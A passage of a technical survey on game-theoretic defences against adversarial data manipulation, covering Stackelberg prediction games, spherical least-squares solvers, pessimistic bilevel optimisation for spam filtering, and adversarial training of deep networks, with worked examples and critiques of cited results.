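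The filter affects the attacker's edits differently under a penalty than under a budget, although Brückner and Scheffer call the two equivalent. With the hinge loss, an attacker under a penalty who decides to edit a message moves it by $n\,c_i^A\|w\|/\rho_A$, so larger weights lead to larger edits. A fixed budget stays the same for every filter.

The linear loss is $\ell_A(z,y)=z$. This attacker wants every score to be as low as possible, whether the message is spam or not. The slope is 1 everywhere, so $\tau_i=-n\,c_i^A/\rho_A$, and the edit lowers the score of message $i$ by

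$$\kappa_i=\frac{n\,c_i^A}{\rho_A}\|w\|^2 .$$

A learner with the hinge loss incurs no loss on the altered message if $y_i(w^{\top}x_i-\kappa_i)\ge1$. When $\kappa_i$ has the same value $\kappa$ for every message, this means

$$w^{\top}x_i\ge 1+\kappa\ \text{ for spam},\qquad w^{\top}x_i\le-(1-\kappa)\ \text{ for legitimate mail}.$$

For example, suppose all messages have weight $1/n$, with $\|w\|^2=2$ and $\rho_A=4$. Then $\kappa=0.5$, and before the attack spam must score at least 1.5 and legitimate mail at most $-0.5$. The attack lowers both thresholds by 0.5, to 1 and $-1$, the ordinary margins of a support vector machine. Li and Shawe-Taylor had already proposed a support vector machine with uneven margins in 2003, for sorting Chinese documents. In their version the user sets $\kappa$ directly, whereas here it follows from $\rho_A$ and the weights. A larger $\rho_A$ penalizes editing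 more heavily, so as it grows, $\kappa$ approaches zero and the filter becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

In the derivation, legitimate mail needs less margin than spam because its move takes it further from the threshold. With equal weights, it moves exactly as far as spam does. Brückner and Scheffer find the uneven margins intuitive for a different reason, which is that spam varies greatly while legitimate mail hardly changes. If honest senders change nothing, a legitimate message that scored $-0.5$ stays there. The filter still delivers it, but with only half the margin that the learner had counted on.

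The linear loss also rewards the attacker for lowering the score of spam that already gets through. The logistic loss from Nash logistic regression reduces this incentive, because its slope $\sigma(z)$ approaches zero for low scores. The equation for each message becomes

$$\tau_i=-\frac{n\,c_i^A}{\rho_A}\,\sigma\big(w^{\top}x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2\big).$$

This equation has no simple formula for its solution, but a computer finds the root quickly. With equal weights, $\|w\|=1$ and $\rho_A=1$, a spam message that scored 2 has $\tau\approx-0.77$ and drops to about 1.23. A legitimate message that scored $-2$ has $\tau\approx-0.11$ and drops only to about $-2.11$. The linear attacker would have lowered both scores by 1. Brückner and Scheffer saw the same difference on email. With $\rho_A=4$, the logistic attacker made about 3 word changes to the average legitimate message, roughly a tenth as many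 as to the average spam message. The logistic loss meets the conditions for both Theorem 1 and sequential quadratic programming.

This attacker responds to a given filter exactly as in Nash logistic regression, but the learner chooses the weights differently. At a Nash equilibrium, the learner fits $w$ to the altered messages as if they would stay the same whatever filter it chose. A learner that commits first takes into account that each $\tau_i$ changes with $w$.

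### Squared losses for both players

With the logistic loss, the learner may end up with a filter that is only locally optimal. Bishop and colleagues (2020) found a version of the game in which it can compute the best commitment itself. Each training example consists of features $x_i$, a true value $y_i$ and a target $z_i$, the prediction that the attacker would like to get. For someone applying for health insurance, $y_i$ might be the true expected cost and $z_i$ a lower figure. The attacker sees the linear predictor $w$ and chooses

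$$x_i'=\arg\min_{x'}\ (w^{\top}x'-z_i)^2+\gamma\|x'-x_i\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the price of editing, as $\rho_A$ did before. The learner minimises $\sum_i(w^{\top}x_i'-y_i)^2$, with no penalty on its weights.

The attacker's loss is convex, so again $x_i'=x_i+\tau_iw$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\tau_i=(z_i-w^{\top}x_i')/\gamma$. This time the equation is linear in $\tau_i$, and its solution is

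$$\tau_i=\frac{z_i-w^{\top}x_i}{\gamma+\|w\|^2}.$$

With $\alpha=\|w\|^2/\gamma$, the prediction on the altered example is

$$w^{\top}x_i'=\frac{w^{\top}x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha}.$$

The result is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the attacker's target. The target gets more weight when editing is cheap or when the learner uses large weights. Stacking the examples as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the values in vectors $y$ and $z$, the learner's problem becomes

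$$\min_{w}\ \left\|\frac{Xw+\alpha z}{1+\alpha}-y\right\|^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

This is a fractional program, since the unknown weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator. The attacker's optimisation has disappeared.

As a check, take a single email with one feature $x=1$, a true value of 1, an attacker's target of 0 and $\gamma=1$. If nobody edited the email, $w=1$ would predict it perfectly. With an attacker, the prediction is $w/(1+w^2)$, which peaks at 0.5 when $w=1$, so the learner's loss is 0.25. The attacker has moved the feature from 1 to 0.5, which lowers its objective from 1 to 0.5. Raising the weight above 1 increases the learner's loss. At $w=2$, the attacker moves the feature to 0.2, the prediction falls to 0.4, and the loss rises to 0.36.

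The meta-review from the conference that published Bishop and colleagues' paper acknowledges the provably optimal solution but notes that the setting "seems to be fairly narrow". The model requires a linear predictor, squared losses for both the learner and the attacker, and a known target for every training example.

### From a fraction to a sphere

The fractional program is not convex. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss via Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, found new variables in which the fraction disappears:

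$$\tilde w=\frac{2}{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1+\alpha)}\,w,\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

Because $\|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha$, these variables always lie on a sphere of radius 1:

$$\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=\frac{4\alpha+(\alpha-1)^2}{(\alpha+1)^2}=1 .$$

The two parts of the prediction are now linear, since $w/(1+\alpha)=\tfrac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}\tilde w$ and $\alpha/(1+\alpha)=\tfrac12(1+\tilde\alpha)$. Substituting them gives an ordinary least squares problem with one constraint:

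$$\min_{\tilde w,\,\tilde\alpha}\ \left\|\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}X\tilde w+\frac{\tilde\alpha}{2}z-\Big(y-\frac z2\Big)\right\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1 .$$

The learner recovers its weights from $w=\sqrt\gamma\,\tilde w/(1-\tilde\alpha)$. For the single email, the objective is $(\tilde w/2-1)^2$ on a circle. It is smallest where $\tilde w$ is largest, at $\tilde w=1$ and $\tilde\alpha=0$, which gives $w=1$ and a loss of 0.25 as before.

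The change of variables is the stereographic projection, which maps a plane onto a sphere. Zero weights correspond to the south pole, $\tilde\alpha=-1$. The north pole corresponds to infinitely large weights, where every prediction equals the attacker's target. No predictor with finite weights corresponds to the north pole, so Wang and colleagues assume that the original problem has a solution. This assumption fails, for example, when the only data point has $x=0$ and $y=z=1$. The prediction is then $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which gets closer to the true value as the weights grow but never reaches it.

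A sphere is not a convex set, but there is an exact test for a global minimum of a quadratic function on it. Let $\mathbf r$ contain $\tilde w$ and $\tilde\alpha$, and write the objective as $\mathbf r^{\top}H\mathbf r+2g^{\top}\mathbf r$ plus a constant. A point $\mathbf r$ on the sphere is a global minimum exactly when some number $\lambda$ satisfies

$$(H+\lambda I)\mathbf r=-g\quad\text{and}\quad H+\lambda I\succeq0 .$$

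The second condition means that $H+\lambda I$ is positive semidefinite, so $q^{\top}(H+\lambda I)q\ge0$ for every vector $q$. The equation alone does not guarantee a global minimum, because it also holds at maxima and at any local minimum. For the single email it holds at $w=-1$, which gives the largest possible loss, 2.25.

### Faster solvers, 2020 to 2026

Bishop and colleagues worked on the fractional program directly, with a method that repeatedly guesses the lowest possible loss. Wang and colleagues describe it in their 2021 paper. For a guess $q$, the method checks whether

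$$\|Xw+\alpha z-(1+\alpha)y\|^2-q(1+\alpha)^2$$

can be negative for any $w$ and $\alpha$ with $\|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha$. If so, some predictor has a loss below $q$ and the next guess is lower. If not, the next guess is higher. Each check is itself a nonconvex problem, but it has a quadratic objective and only one quadratic constraint. A result called the S-lemma turns such a problem into a semidefinite program, an optimisation with a linear objective over matrices that must be positive semidefinite. Every check halves the remaining interval, and in Wang and colleagues' tests the method needed about 30 semidefinite programs for each data set.

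In 2021 Wang and colleagues reduced these to a single program by making the guess one of the unknowns. They look for the largest $\mu$ for which some $\lambda$ makes

$$\|Xw+\alpha z-(1+\alpha)y\|^2-\mu(1+\alpha)^2+\lambda\Big(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}-\alpha\Big)$$

nonnegative for all $w$ and $\alpha$. The last bracket is zero for every real predictor, so no predictor can have a loss below $\mu$. By the S-lemma, the largest such $\mu$ equals the lowest loss exactly. For the single email, $\mu=0.25$ and $\lambda=1$ turn the expression into

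$$2\Big(w-\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\alpha-1}{2}\Big)^2 ,$$

which is a sum of squares and therefore never negative. It is zero only at $w=1$ and $\alpha=1$, the solution found above.

Solving a semidefinite program with thousands of features is still slow, because the work in each step grows with the cube of the number of features. Wang and colleagues noticed that a change of coordinates makes all the matrices diagonal except for the last row and column. The program then becomes a second-order cone program, a simpler type of convex problem in which each step takes time proportional to the number of features. The change of coordinates requires computing all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of one large matrix (a spectral decomposition).

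They report a speed-up of more than 20,000 times over the repeated guessing. On 1,000 samples with 2,000 features, the time fell from 7,496 seconds (about two hours) to 0.37 seconds. The 0.37 seconds excludes the decomposition, which took another 0.41 seconds. With the decomposition included, the method is about 9,700 times faster.

The decomposition becomes the bottleneck for larger problems, and the spherical form avoids it. Wang and colleagues solved that form in 2022 with a Krylov subspace method, which searches for the solution in a small space that it builds by repeatedly multiplying $g$ by $H$. It never has to form $H$, because it can multiply by the data matrix and then by its transpose. These multiplications can skip zeros in the data, so the running time for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to the number of nonzero entries. They also tested a Newton method that moves across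 the surface of the sphere, but it was slower and has no guarantee of reaching the global minimum.

Wei and colleagues (April 2026) solve the same spherical problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). The method keeps two copies of the unknown. One copy, $\mathbf r$, tries to minimise the least squares objective, the other, $\mathbf s$, must stay on the sphere, and a third vector, $\mathbf v$, accumulates the difference between them. Each round has three steps:

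1. Set $\mathbf r=(H+\tfrac{\rho}{2}I)^{-1}\big(-g+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\mathbf s+\mathbf v)\big)$.
2. Set $\mathbf s=(\mathbf r-\mathbf v)/\|\mathbf r-\mathbf v\|$, which puts $\mathbf s$ back on the sphere.
3. Add $\mathbf s-\mathbf r$ to $\mathbf v$.

The number $\rho$ controls how strongly the method pulls the two copies together. Because the matrix in step 1 stays the same, the program factorises it once and reuses the factors, so each round takes little computation.

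The table gives running times in seconds on artificial data. The times for the cone program include the decomposition, and a dash means the paper gives no time for that method at that size.

| Test | Samples × features | About 30 semidefinite programs | One semidefinite program | Cone program | Krylov method | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2021, dense | 1,000 × 2,000 | 7,496 | 178 | 0.78 | – | – |
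| Wang and colleagues, 2022, dense | 20,000 × 10,000 | – | – | 114 | 6.1 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022, 0.01% nonzero | 15,000 × 30,000 | – | – | 991 | 0.037 | – |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026, dense | 20,000 × 10,000 | – | – | 31 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026, 0.01% nonzero | 15,000 × 30,000 | – | – | 342 | 1.35 | 0.68 |

The largest speedup, from 991 seconds to 0.037, comes from data with about three nonzero features per sample. When 1 percent of the entries were nonzero, the Krylov method was 637 times faster than the cone program at the same size, and on dense data it was about 19 times faster.

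ADMM's speed advantage over the Krylov method is doubtful. Wei and colleagues report that ADMM took half as long on the sparse problem with 15,000 samples, but the Krylov method was about three times faster with 90,000. Their times for the Krylov method are also surprisingly long. It took 1.35 seconds on a recent laptop, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.037 seconds on an older machine for a problem of the same size and density. The cone program, as expected, ran about three times faster on the newer computer. The software or its settings may explain the slower Krylov times, and if the method can still run in 0.037 seconds, it is much faster than ADMM.

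Wei and colleagues also claim that ADMM always reaches the global optimum, because any point that satisfies the KKT conditions is globally optimal. But such a point is globally optimal only if $H+\lambda I$ is also positive semidefinite. The claim fails on a sample of two examples with $\gamma=1$. The first has $x=1$, $y=0.1$ and $z=0$, and the second has $x=0$, $y=1$ and $z=2$. The best predictor is $w=1$, with a loss of 0.16, but $w=-1$ is a local minimum, with a loss of 0.36. If ADMM starts at $w=-1$ with $\mathbf v=0$ and $\rho=10$, it stays there, and a larger $\rho$ does not help.

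In their own tests on data about wine, buildings and insurance, the method did not get stuck, and its objective was always within 0.01 percent of the cone program's. A learner who wants to be certain can compute $\lambda=-\mathbf r^{\top}(H\mathbf r+g)$ at the end and check that the smallest eigenvalue of $H+\lambda I$ is not negative. At $w=-1$ in the example, this eigenvalue is $-0.05$, so the point fails.

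All of these solvers minimise the loss on a finite training sample, and even an exact minimum may be a poor estimate if the sample is unrepresentative. Li and Liu (2024) studied this problem in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation in Solving the Stackelberg Prediction Game*. According to Wei and colleagues, Li and Liu proved that the spherical method's estimation error is bounded when the data follow certain probabilistic models.

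## The pessimistic view: planning for the worst of several best responses

In Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 program, the learner minimises its loss against the worst of the attacker's best responses. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues argue that planning for the worst case doesn't change the resulting filter, because the model allows the attacker only one best response in feature space. They therefore wanted a game in which the attacker has several different best responses.

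### Optimistic and pessimistic solutions

Suppose that filter A lets through either an advertisement or a phishing email, and that both earn the spammer the same. The advertisement costs the learner 1 and the phishing email costs it 5. Filter B leaves the spammer a single best response, which costs the learner 3. The learner can choose between the filters in two ways:

$$\text{optimistic: }\min_w\min_{D'\in B(w)}C_L(w,D'),\qquad \text{pessimistic: }\min_w\max_{D'\in B(w)}C_L(w,D').$$

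An optimistic learner assumes that the spammer will break the tie in the learner's favour, so it expects a loss of 1 from filter A and chooses it. A pessimistic learner expects a loss of 5 from filter A, so it chooses filter B, which gives a loss of 3 however the spammer breaks the tie. If the optimistic learner is wrong about the spammer, its loss is 5.

The pessimistic view is milder than the minimax strategy. Suppose the spammer could also get a virus past filter B, causing the learner a loss of 9 but earning the spammer less. A minimax learner would prepare for the virus, but a pessimistic learner ignores it because sending it is not a best response.

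Benfield and colleagues find the optimistic view plausible for data poisoning, where the learner moves second and is not trying to harm the attacker, but implausible when a spammer moves second.

### An attacker who chooses word frequencies

In Benfield and colleagues' game, the attacker writes new messages instead of editing old ones. The learner trains on $n$ old messages $x_i$ together with $m$ messages $g_i(\theta)$ from the attacker, whose true labels are $y_i'$:

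$$C_L(w,\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_L(w^{\top}x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_L(w^{\top}g_i(\theta),y_i'),\qquad C_A(w,\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_A(w^{\top}g_i(\theta),y_i').$$

Both players use the logistic loss, but the attacker swaps the labels because it wants spam to look legitimate. Each player's objective also includes a penalty on the weights, which is omitted here. The attacker's objective has no penalty for transforming the data.

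The attacker can't gradually adjust the ones and zeros that record a message's words, so it chooses how often each word appears. For each word $j$ in each message $i$, the model draws a random number $u_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 and then keeps it fixed. If $\beta_j$ is the share of messages without the word, the word should appear whenever $u_{ij}>\beta_j$. This rule jumps from 0 to 1, so Benfield and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve:

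$$g_{ij}(\theta)=\frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\alpha_j(u_{ij}-\beta_j)\big)}{2}.$$

The attacker's choice $\theta$ consists of all the $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, where $\alpha_j$ sets the steepness of the curve. With $\alpha_j=100$ and $\beta_j=0.7$, a draw of 0.8 gives almost exactly 1 and a draw of 0.6 gives almost exactly 0. A draw of 0.705 gives 0.73 of a word. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the attacker chooses 2,000 numbers, no matter how many messages it sends.

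The attacker's cost is not convex in these numbers, and Benfield and colleagues assume only that both costs have continuous second derivatives. They prove that an attacker with one message has more than one best response, because replacing $\alpha_j$ with $-\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ with $2u_{ij}-\beta_j$ gives another. But the new numbers produce the same message, so the learner's cost does not change. They raised this objection against the 2011 model.

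The attacker can always do slightly better by making suspicious words rarer and innocent words more common, because the curve approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. Strictly speaking, the attacker therefore has no best response to any filter with a nonzero weight, although rounding hides this on a computer.

### From the value function to a system of equations

Without convexity, the learner cannot safely replace the attacker's problem with its KKT conditions. Benfield and colleagues start instead from the attacker's lowest possible cost, its value function:

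$$v(w)=\min_{\theta}C_A(w,\theta),\qquad B(w)=\{\theta: C_A(w,\theta)\le v(w)\}.$$

This description of the best responses is true by definition and needs no convexity. The learner now minimises

$$\varphi(w)=\max_{\theta}\{C_L(w,\theta): C_A(w,\theta)\le v(w)\}.$$

Under several assumptions, they prove that a locally optimal filter satisfies the first two of the following equations for some $\lambda\ge0$. These two equations do not ensure that the attacker is playing a best response, so they add the third:

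$$\nabla_wC_L=0,\qquad \nabla_\theta C_L-\lambda\nabla_\theta C_A=0,\qquad \nabla_\theta C_A=0 .$$

At an exact solution, the third equation turns the second into $\nabla_\theta C_L=0$, and $\lambda$ no longer matters.

With 1,000 words there are 5,000 equations and only 3,001 unknowns. Benfield and colleagues use the Levenberg-Marquardt method, which tries to make the sum of the squared errors in the equations as small as possible. If $\Phi$ is the list of errors at the current point and $J$ the matrix of its derivatives, the method computes the step $d$ from

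$$(J^{\top}J+\eta I)\,d=-J^{\top}\Phi .$$

A large $\eta$ gives short steps down the slope of the squared error. With $\eta$ near zero, the method takes the step that best fits a linear approximation of the equations. Benfield and colleagues divide $\eta$ by 10 when progress over five rounds is slow, and shorten any step that does not reduce the error enough. In the runs they plotted, the squared error always fell below $10^{-8}$.

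A small error does not guarantee a good filter. The value $v(w)$ no longer appears in the equations, so a point that is not a best response can also satisfy them if the attacker's gradient is zero there. For example, all the equations hold if every $\alpha_j$ is 0, every $\beta_j$ is the average of that word's draws, and the learner fits its weights to the result. Each of the attacker's messages then contains half of every word, which is a poor strategy for evading a filter.

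The equation $\nabla_wC_L=0$ also treats the attacker's messages as fixed, as a learner does at a Nash equilibrium. In Bishop and colleagues' game with a single email, the learner's best commitment is $w=1$, and the attacker responds with $x'=0.5$. The learner's cost is $(wx'-1)^2$, and its slope in $w$ with $x'$ fixed is $-0.5$ at this point, so the equation does not hold there. The learner stays at $w=1$ only because the attacker would respond to a larger weight with a smaller $x'$.

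Benfield and colleagues' theorem does not cover this game because it assumes that, near the solution, the attacker's extra cost grows at least in proportion to the attacker's distance from the nearest best response. A smooth cost without constraints is flat at its minimum and grows only with the square of the distance. Such a cost can satisfy the assumption only if it is constant near the solution, so the theorem covers hardly any of the games for which they designed the method.

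In their tests, the resulting filter depended heavily on the starting values of $\beta_j$. A likely reason is the starting steepness of 1,000. At that steepness, if $\beta_j$ is more than about 0.01 from every draw for that word, a small change in it has almost no effect on the messages, so the method tends to leave it where it is. Benfield and colleagues got the most consistent results when the attacker started with the word frequencies of a sample of real messages. Their printed formula sets $\beta_j$ to the share of messages that contain the word, but they define it as the share that do not, so a correct implementation uses one minus that frequency. With well-chosen starting points, the filters beat the 2011 model on later years of email, though not on the earliest ones.

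### Limits on what the attacker may change

An attacker with no transformation cost may write nonsense. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, illustrate this with BERT, a Google language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. When they changed a fake warning about a compromised account to say that the account was "in danger", the attacker's loss fell to 0.869 and the meaning stayed the same. A string of random letters lowered the loss to 0.443, so an unrestricted attacker would prefer the random letters.

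They therefore require every altered message $x_i'$ to stay similar to its original $x_i^0$:

$$\frac{x_i'\cdot x_i^0}{\|x_i'\|\,\|x_i^0\|}\ge\delta .$$

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. It was 0.992 for the reworded warning and 0.735 for the random letters, so a threshold of $\delta=0.9$ allows only the first. The 2011 method could not use such a limit, because it relies on a squared distance and an unrestricted feature space.

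The new constraints add multipliers and conditions of the form $a\ge0$, $b\ge0$ and $ab=0$ to the equations. Benfield and colleagues rewrite each set of conditions as the equation $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}-a-b=0$. This has a kink at $a=b=0$, so they use a version of the Levenberg-Marquardt method that handles kinks. Across 100 random starting points, the restricted attacker gave much more consistent filters than the unrestricted one. A threshold of 0.9 gave the worst median performance of the three they compared, and they suspect it still left the attacker too much freedom.

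The cosine limit restricts the direction of a message but not its length, so a best response may not exist. Suppose a spam message scores 3 and every allowed direction has a positive score. Halving all the message's numbers halves its score and leaves its cosine with the original at 1, so the attacker can keep shrinking the message without ever reaching a best response. If some allowed direction has a negative score, the attacker can lower the score without limit by lengthening the message. A best response exists only if the lowest score in any allowed direction is exactly zero. Limiting the length as well would solve this problem.

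Even with that repair, pessimism would not change the filter. The proof that ties exist shifts part of the score from one feature to another. With weights $(1,2)$, for example, the messages $(4,1)$ and $(6,0)$ both score 6, and the learner's loss is the same for both because it depends only on the score. The attacker's logistic loss always falls as the score of a spam message falls, so all its best responses have the same lowest score. The allowed region is also convex at the thresholds tested, 0.9 to 0.999, since the proof of non-convexity works only for negative thresholds. The 2025 model's contribution is a different measure of similarity, which may suit text better than squared distance.

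Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, extend the approach to predicting numbers. In their example, the owner of a house 4 km from a train station understates the distance to get a higher valuation. The owner has a target valuation, as in Bishop and colleagues' model, but the cosine limit replaces the penalty for editing. Because the attacker changes the original features instead of a list of numbers from a language model, the learner can see which false statements the model predicts and which features need only a small change to shift the valuation.

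The gap in the cosine limit is more serious here. The linear predictor has no constant term, so multiplying every feature by 1.25 raises a valuation from £400,000 to £500,000 and leaves the cosine at 1, even though the house now appears to be 5 km from the station. The owner can reach any positive target by scaling the features this way. Many other changes also reach the target, but they all give the same prediction and therefore the same loss for the learner.

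### Smoothing the problem

Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, study pessimistic problems in general and use spam filtering as one application. These problems are difficult because the pessimistic cost $\varphi(w)$ can have kinks or jumps. Suppose the learner chooses $w$ between 0 and 1, the attacker chooses $x'$ between $-1$ and 1, and the costs are $C_L=w+x'$ and $C_A=wx'$. For any positive $w$, the attacker picks $x'=-1$ and the learner's cost is $w-1$. At $w=0$ the attacker is indifferent, and the learner's worst-case cost is 1. The learner wants $w$ as close to zero as possible but not equal to zero, so there is no pessimistic solution.

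The method uses two copies of the attacker's response, $y$ and $z$:

$$\varphi(w)=\min_z\max_y\{C_L(w,y): C_A(w,y)\le C_A(w,z)\}.$$

The copy $z$ finds the attacker's lowest cost. The copy $y$ finds the response that hurts the learner most among those that are no worse for the attacker than $z$. The method then replaces the constraint with a penalty of size $M$ and adds small quadratic terms:

$$\psi=C_L(w,y)-M\big[C_A(w,y)-C_A(w,z)\big]+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|z\|^2-\varepsilon\,y^{\top}z-\frac{\varepsilon'}{2}\|y\|^2 .$$

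The last term comes from a longer version of the work, by Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*. Under their assumptions, the quadratic terms leave exactly one optimal pair $(y,z)$ for each filter. The smoothed cost then has the gradient

$$\nabla_wC_L(w,y)-M\big[\nabla_wC_A(w,y)-\nabla_wC_A(w,z)\big].$$

The term with $M$ accounts for the filter's effect on the attacker's response, which the equation $\nabla_wC_L=0$ left out. In the single-email game with $w=1$ and $M=100$, if we ignore the small quadratic terms, $z=0.5$ and $y\approx0.4975$. The direct part of the gradient is about $-0.500$ and the term with $M$ is about $0.501$, so they almost cancel, as they should at the best commitment.

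Computing the optimal $y$ and $z$ for every filter would take a long time, so the algorithm only follows them approximately. Each round has four steps:

1. Move $y$ one step up the gradient of $\psi$ and $z$ one step down.
2. Put the new $y$ and $z$ into the formula for the learner's gradient.
3. Move $w$ one step down that gradient.
4. Increase $M$, and reduce the quadratic terms and the step sizes.

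This is a single-loop method because it never stops to solve the attacker's problem completely. Unlike the Levenberg-Marquardt method, it needs no second derivatives. Cao and colleagues tested it on a problem where the attacker cares only about the sum of its 100 numbers, so many choices tie. All ten runs came close to the known solution, taking about one second on average. One earlier gradient method also succeeded ten times but took 87 seconds, and another succeeded nine times in about 4 seconds.

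If the learner could find the exact minimum of each smoothed problem, any limit of these minima would be a pessimistic solution, provided that $\varphi$ is lower semicontinuous. This means that the cost never jumps upwards at a limit point, as it did at $w=0$ in the example. In 2025, Cao and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for the algorithm itself, that the gradient of the smoothed cost gets arbitrarily close to zero as the algorithm runs. They also proved that, along some subsequence, no filter close enough to the current one lowers $\varphi$ by more than a small tolerance. Lower semicontinuity already implies this for every filter, good or bad, so we learn nothing about the algorithm from it.

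The 2026 paper also proves that some subsequence of the filters converges to a C-stationary point. Such a point satisfies first-order conditions that a local optimum must meet under suitable assumptions, but it need not be a local optimum. The proof requires, among other things, that each best response to the limiting filter is close to best responses to nearby filters. This excludes ties that appear only at a single filter, as at $w=0$ above. A second algorithm estimates the gradients from random samples of the data and reaches the same kind of point with probability one.

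Cao and colleagues also prove that the smallest squared gradient of the smoothed cost over $K$ rounds can shrink almost as fast as $1/K$, or $1/\sqrt K$ with random samples. These rates require $M$ to grow extremely slowly. Without random samples, the theorem allows $M$ to grow by less than a factor of five over a million rounds, and for rates close to $1/K$ it must hardly grow at all. A learner may therefore solve the smoothed problem quickly while that problem still differs considerably from the original.

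Both papers assume that the attacker's cost is convex in the attacker's data and that the learner's cost is concave in the same data. In their 2025 spam tests, Cao and colleagues used the hinge and logistic losses, which are convex in that data, so the convergence theorems don't cover the filters they tested, although the filters did well.

### When ties matter

A defender of the 2011 model can reply that the transformation cost is a reasonable way to break ties, because if two versions get through equally well, the spammer will send the one closer to the original. Exact ties should then be rare, and a model that rules them out loses little.

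Ties are more plausible when the attacker cares only about delivery. Suppose the attacker has the hinge loss $\max(0,1+s)$, where $s$ is the score of a spam message, and some edits carry no penalty. Every score of $-1$ or below then suits the attacker equally well. The learner's own hinge loss, $\max(0,1-s)$, is 2 at a score of $-1$ and 11 at a score of $-10$, so a pessimistic learner does choose differently here. But the filter delivers the message in both cases, and the recipient is harmed equally. Much of the loss that the learner prepares for therefore comes from using the hinge loss in place of the actual harm of an error.

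Pessimism can also lead the learner to choose a filter with a higher average loss when the attacker is indifferent to the learner's loss. A spammer who earns the same from the advertisement and the phishing email may choose between them for reasons unrelated to the provider. If it sends the phishing email a quarter of the time, the learner's average loss is 2 with filter A and 3 with filter B. Filter B has the lower average loss only if the spammer sends the phishing email more than half the time. A learner that can't tolerate a loss of 5 may still prefer B, but its reason is then risk aversion rather than a belief that the attacker wants to do harm.

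The pessimistic solution also does not protect against near ties. If the phishing email earns the spammer slightly less than the advertisement, it is no longer a best response, and the pessimistic learner switches to filter A. A spammer who slightly misjudges its earnings may still send the phishing email and cause the learner a loss of 5. To guard against this, the learner would have to consider every response that is nearly best for the attacker and decide how large an error to expect.

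## Deep networks: adversarial training and differentiating through the attack

The filters in the earlier games were linear in their features, so the attacker's best response often had a formula. A deep network's scores are neither linear nor convex in its input, so the attacker has to search for a good response numerically.

The usual defense is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues put into its present form in 2018. Let $f_w(x)$ be the scores that a network with weights $w$ gives to the possible classes of an input $x$. The attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ whose size is at most $\varepsilon$. For images, researchers often set $\varepsilon=8/255$, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The learner wants to solve

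$$\min_w\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

In practice, training alternates between the two problems. It first takes a few steps up the gradient of the loss to find a harmful $\delta$ for each training example, cutting $\delta$ back to the permitted size after each step. This attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Training then holds $\delta$ fixed and takes one step down the gradient in $w$.

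Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, say that adversarial training is a Stackelberg game with the learner as leader. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, say that the usual algorithm ignores how the attack depends on the weights, so the learner gains nothing from moving first. Both could be right, because the first claim is about the problem and the second is about how people solve it.

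### An equilibrium for networks of fixed structure

In Gao and colleagues' game, the learner chooses the weights of a network with a given width and depth, with each weight between $-E$ and $E$. The attacker sees the weights and perturbs each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The learner minimises the expected loss and the attacker maximises it. Gao and colleagues prove that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium and that the learner's equilibrium weights solve the adversarial training problem.

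The proof uses continuity. For fixed weights, the loss is continuous in $\delta$, and the permitted perturbations form a closed and bounded set, so every input has a worst perturbation. Some sequence of networks has worst-case losses that approach the lowest possible value. Because the weights are bounded, part of this sequence converges to a network in the class. If that network's worst-case loss were higher than the lowest possible value, the attack that causes it would do nearly as much damage to nearby networks in the sequence, which contradicts their low losses. The limiting network is therefore an equilibrium choice.

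None of these steps requires convexity, unlike Brückner and colleagues' theorem about Nash equilibria. Gao and colleagues point out that earlier work on deep networks looked for Nash equilibria and so had to assume convex strategy sets or randomised classifiers, whereas practitioners train a single network with a fixed structure. The proof shows that a best network exists, but not that gradient descent will find it.

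Their other main result concerns adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. It uses the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner,

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}=\max_{j\ne y} f_w(x)_j-f_w(x)_y ,$$

which is negative when the correct class has the highest score. Gao and colleagues claim that the equilibrium network under this loss has the highest adversarial accuracy of all networks with the same structure. They show that an attack that maximises the margin loss causes an error whenever any permitted attack can. They then assume that the network with the lowest average margin loss also makes the fewest errors. This does not follow, because the margin loss keeps rewarding a network for greater confidence on inputs that it already classifies correctly.

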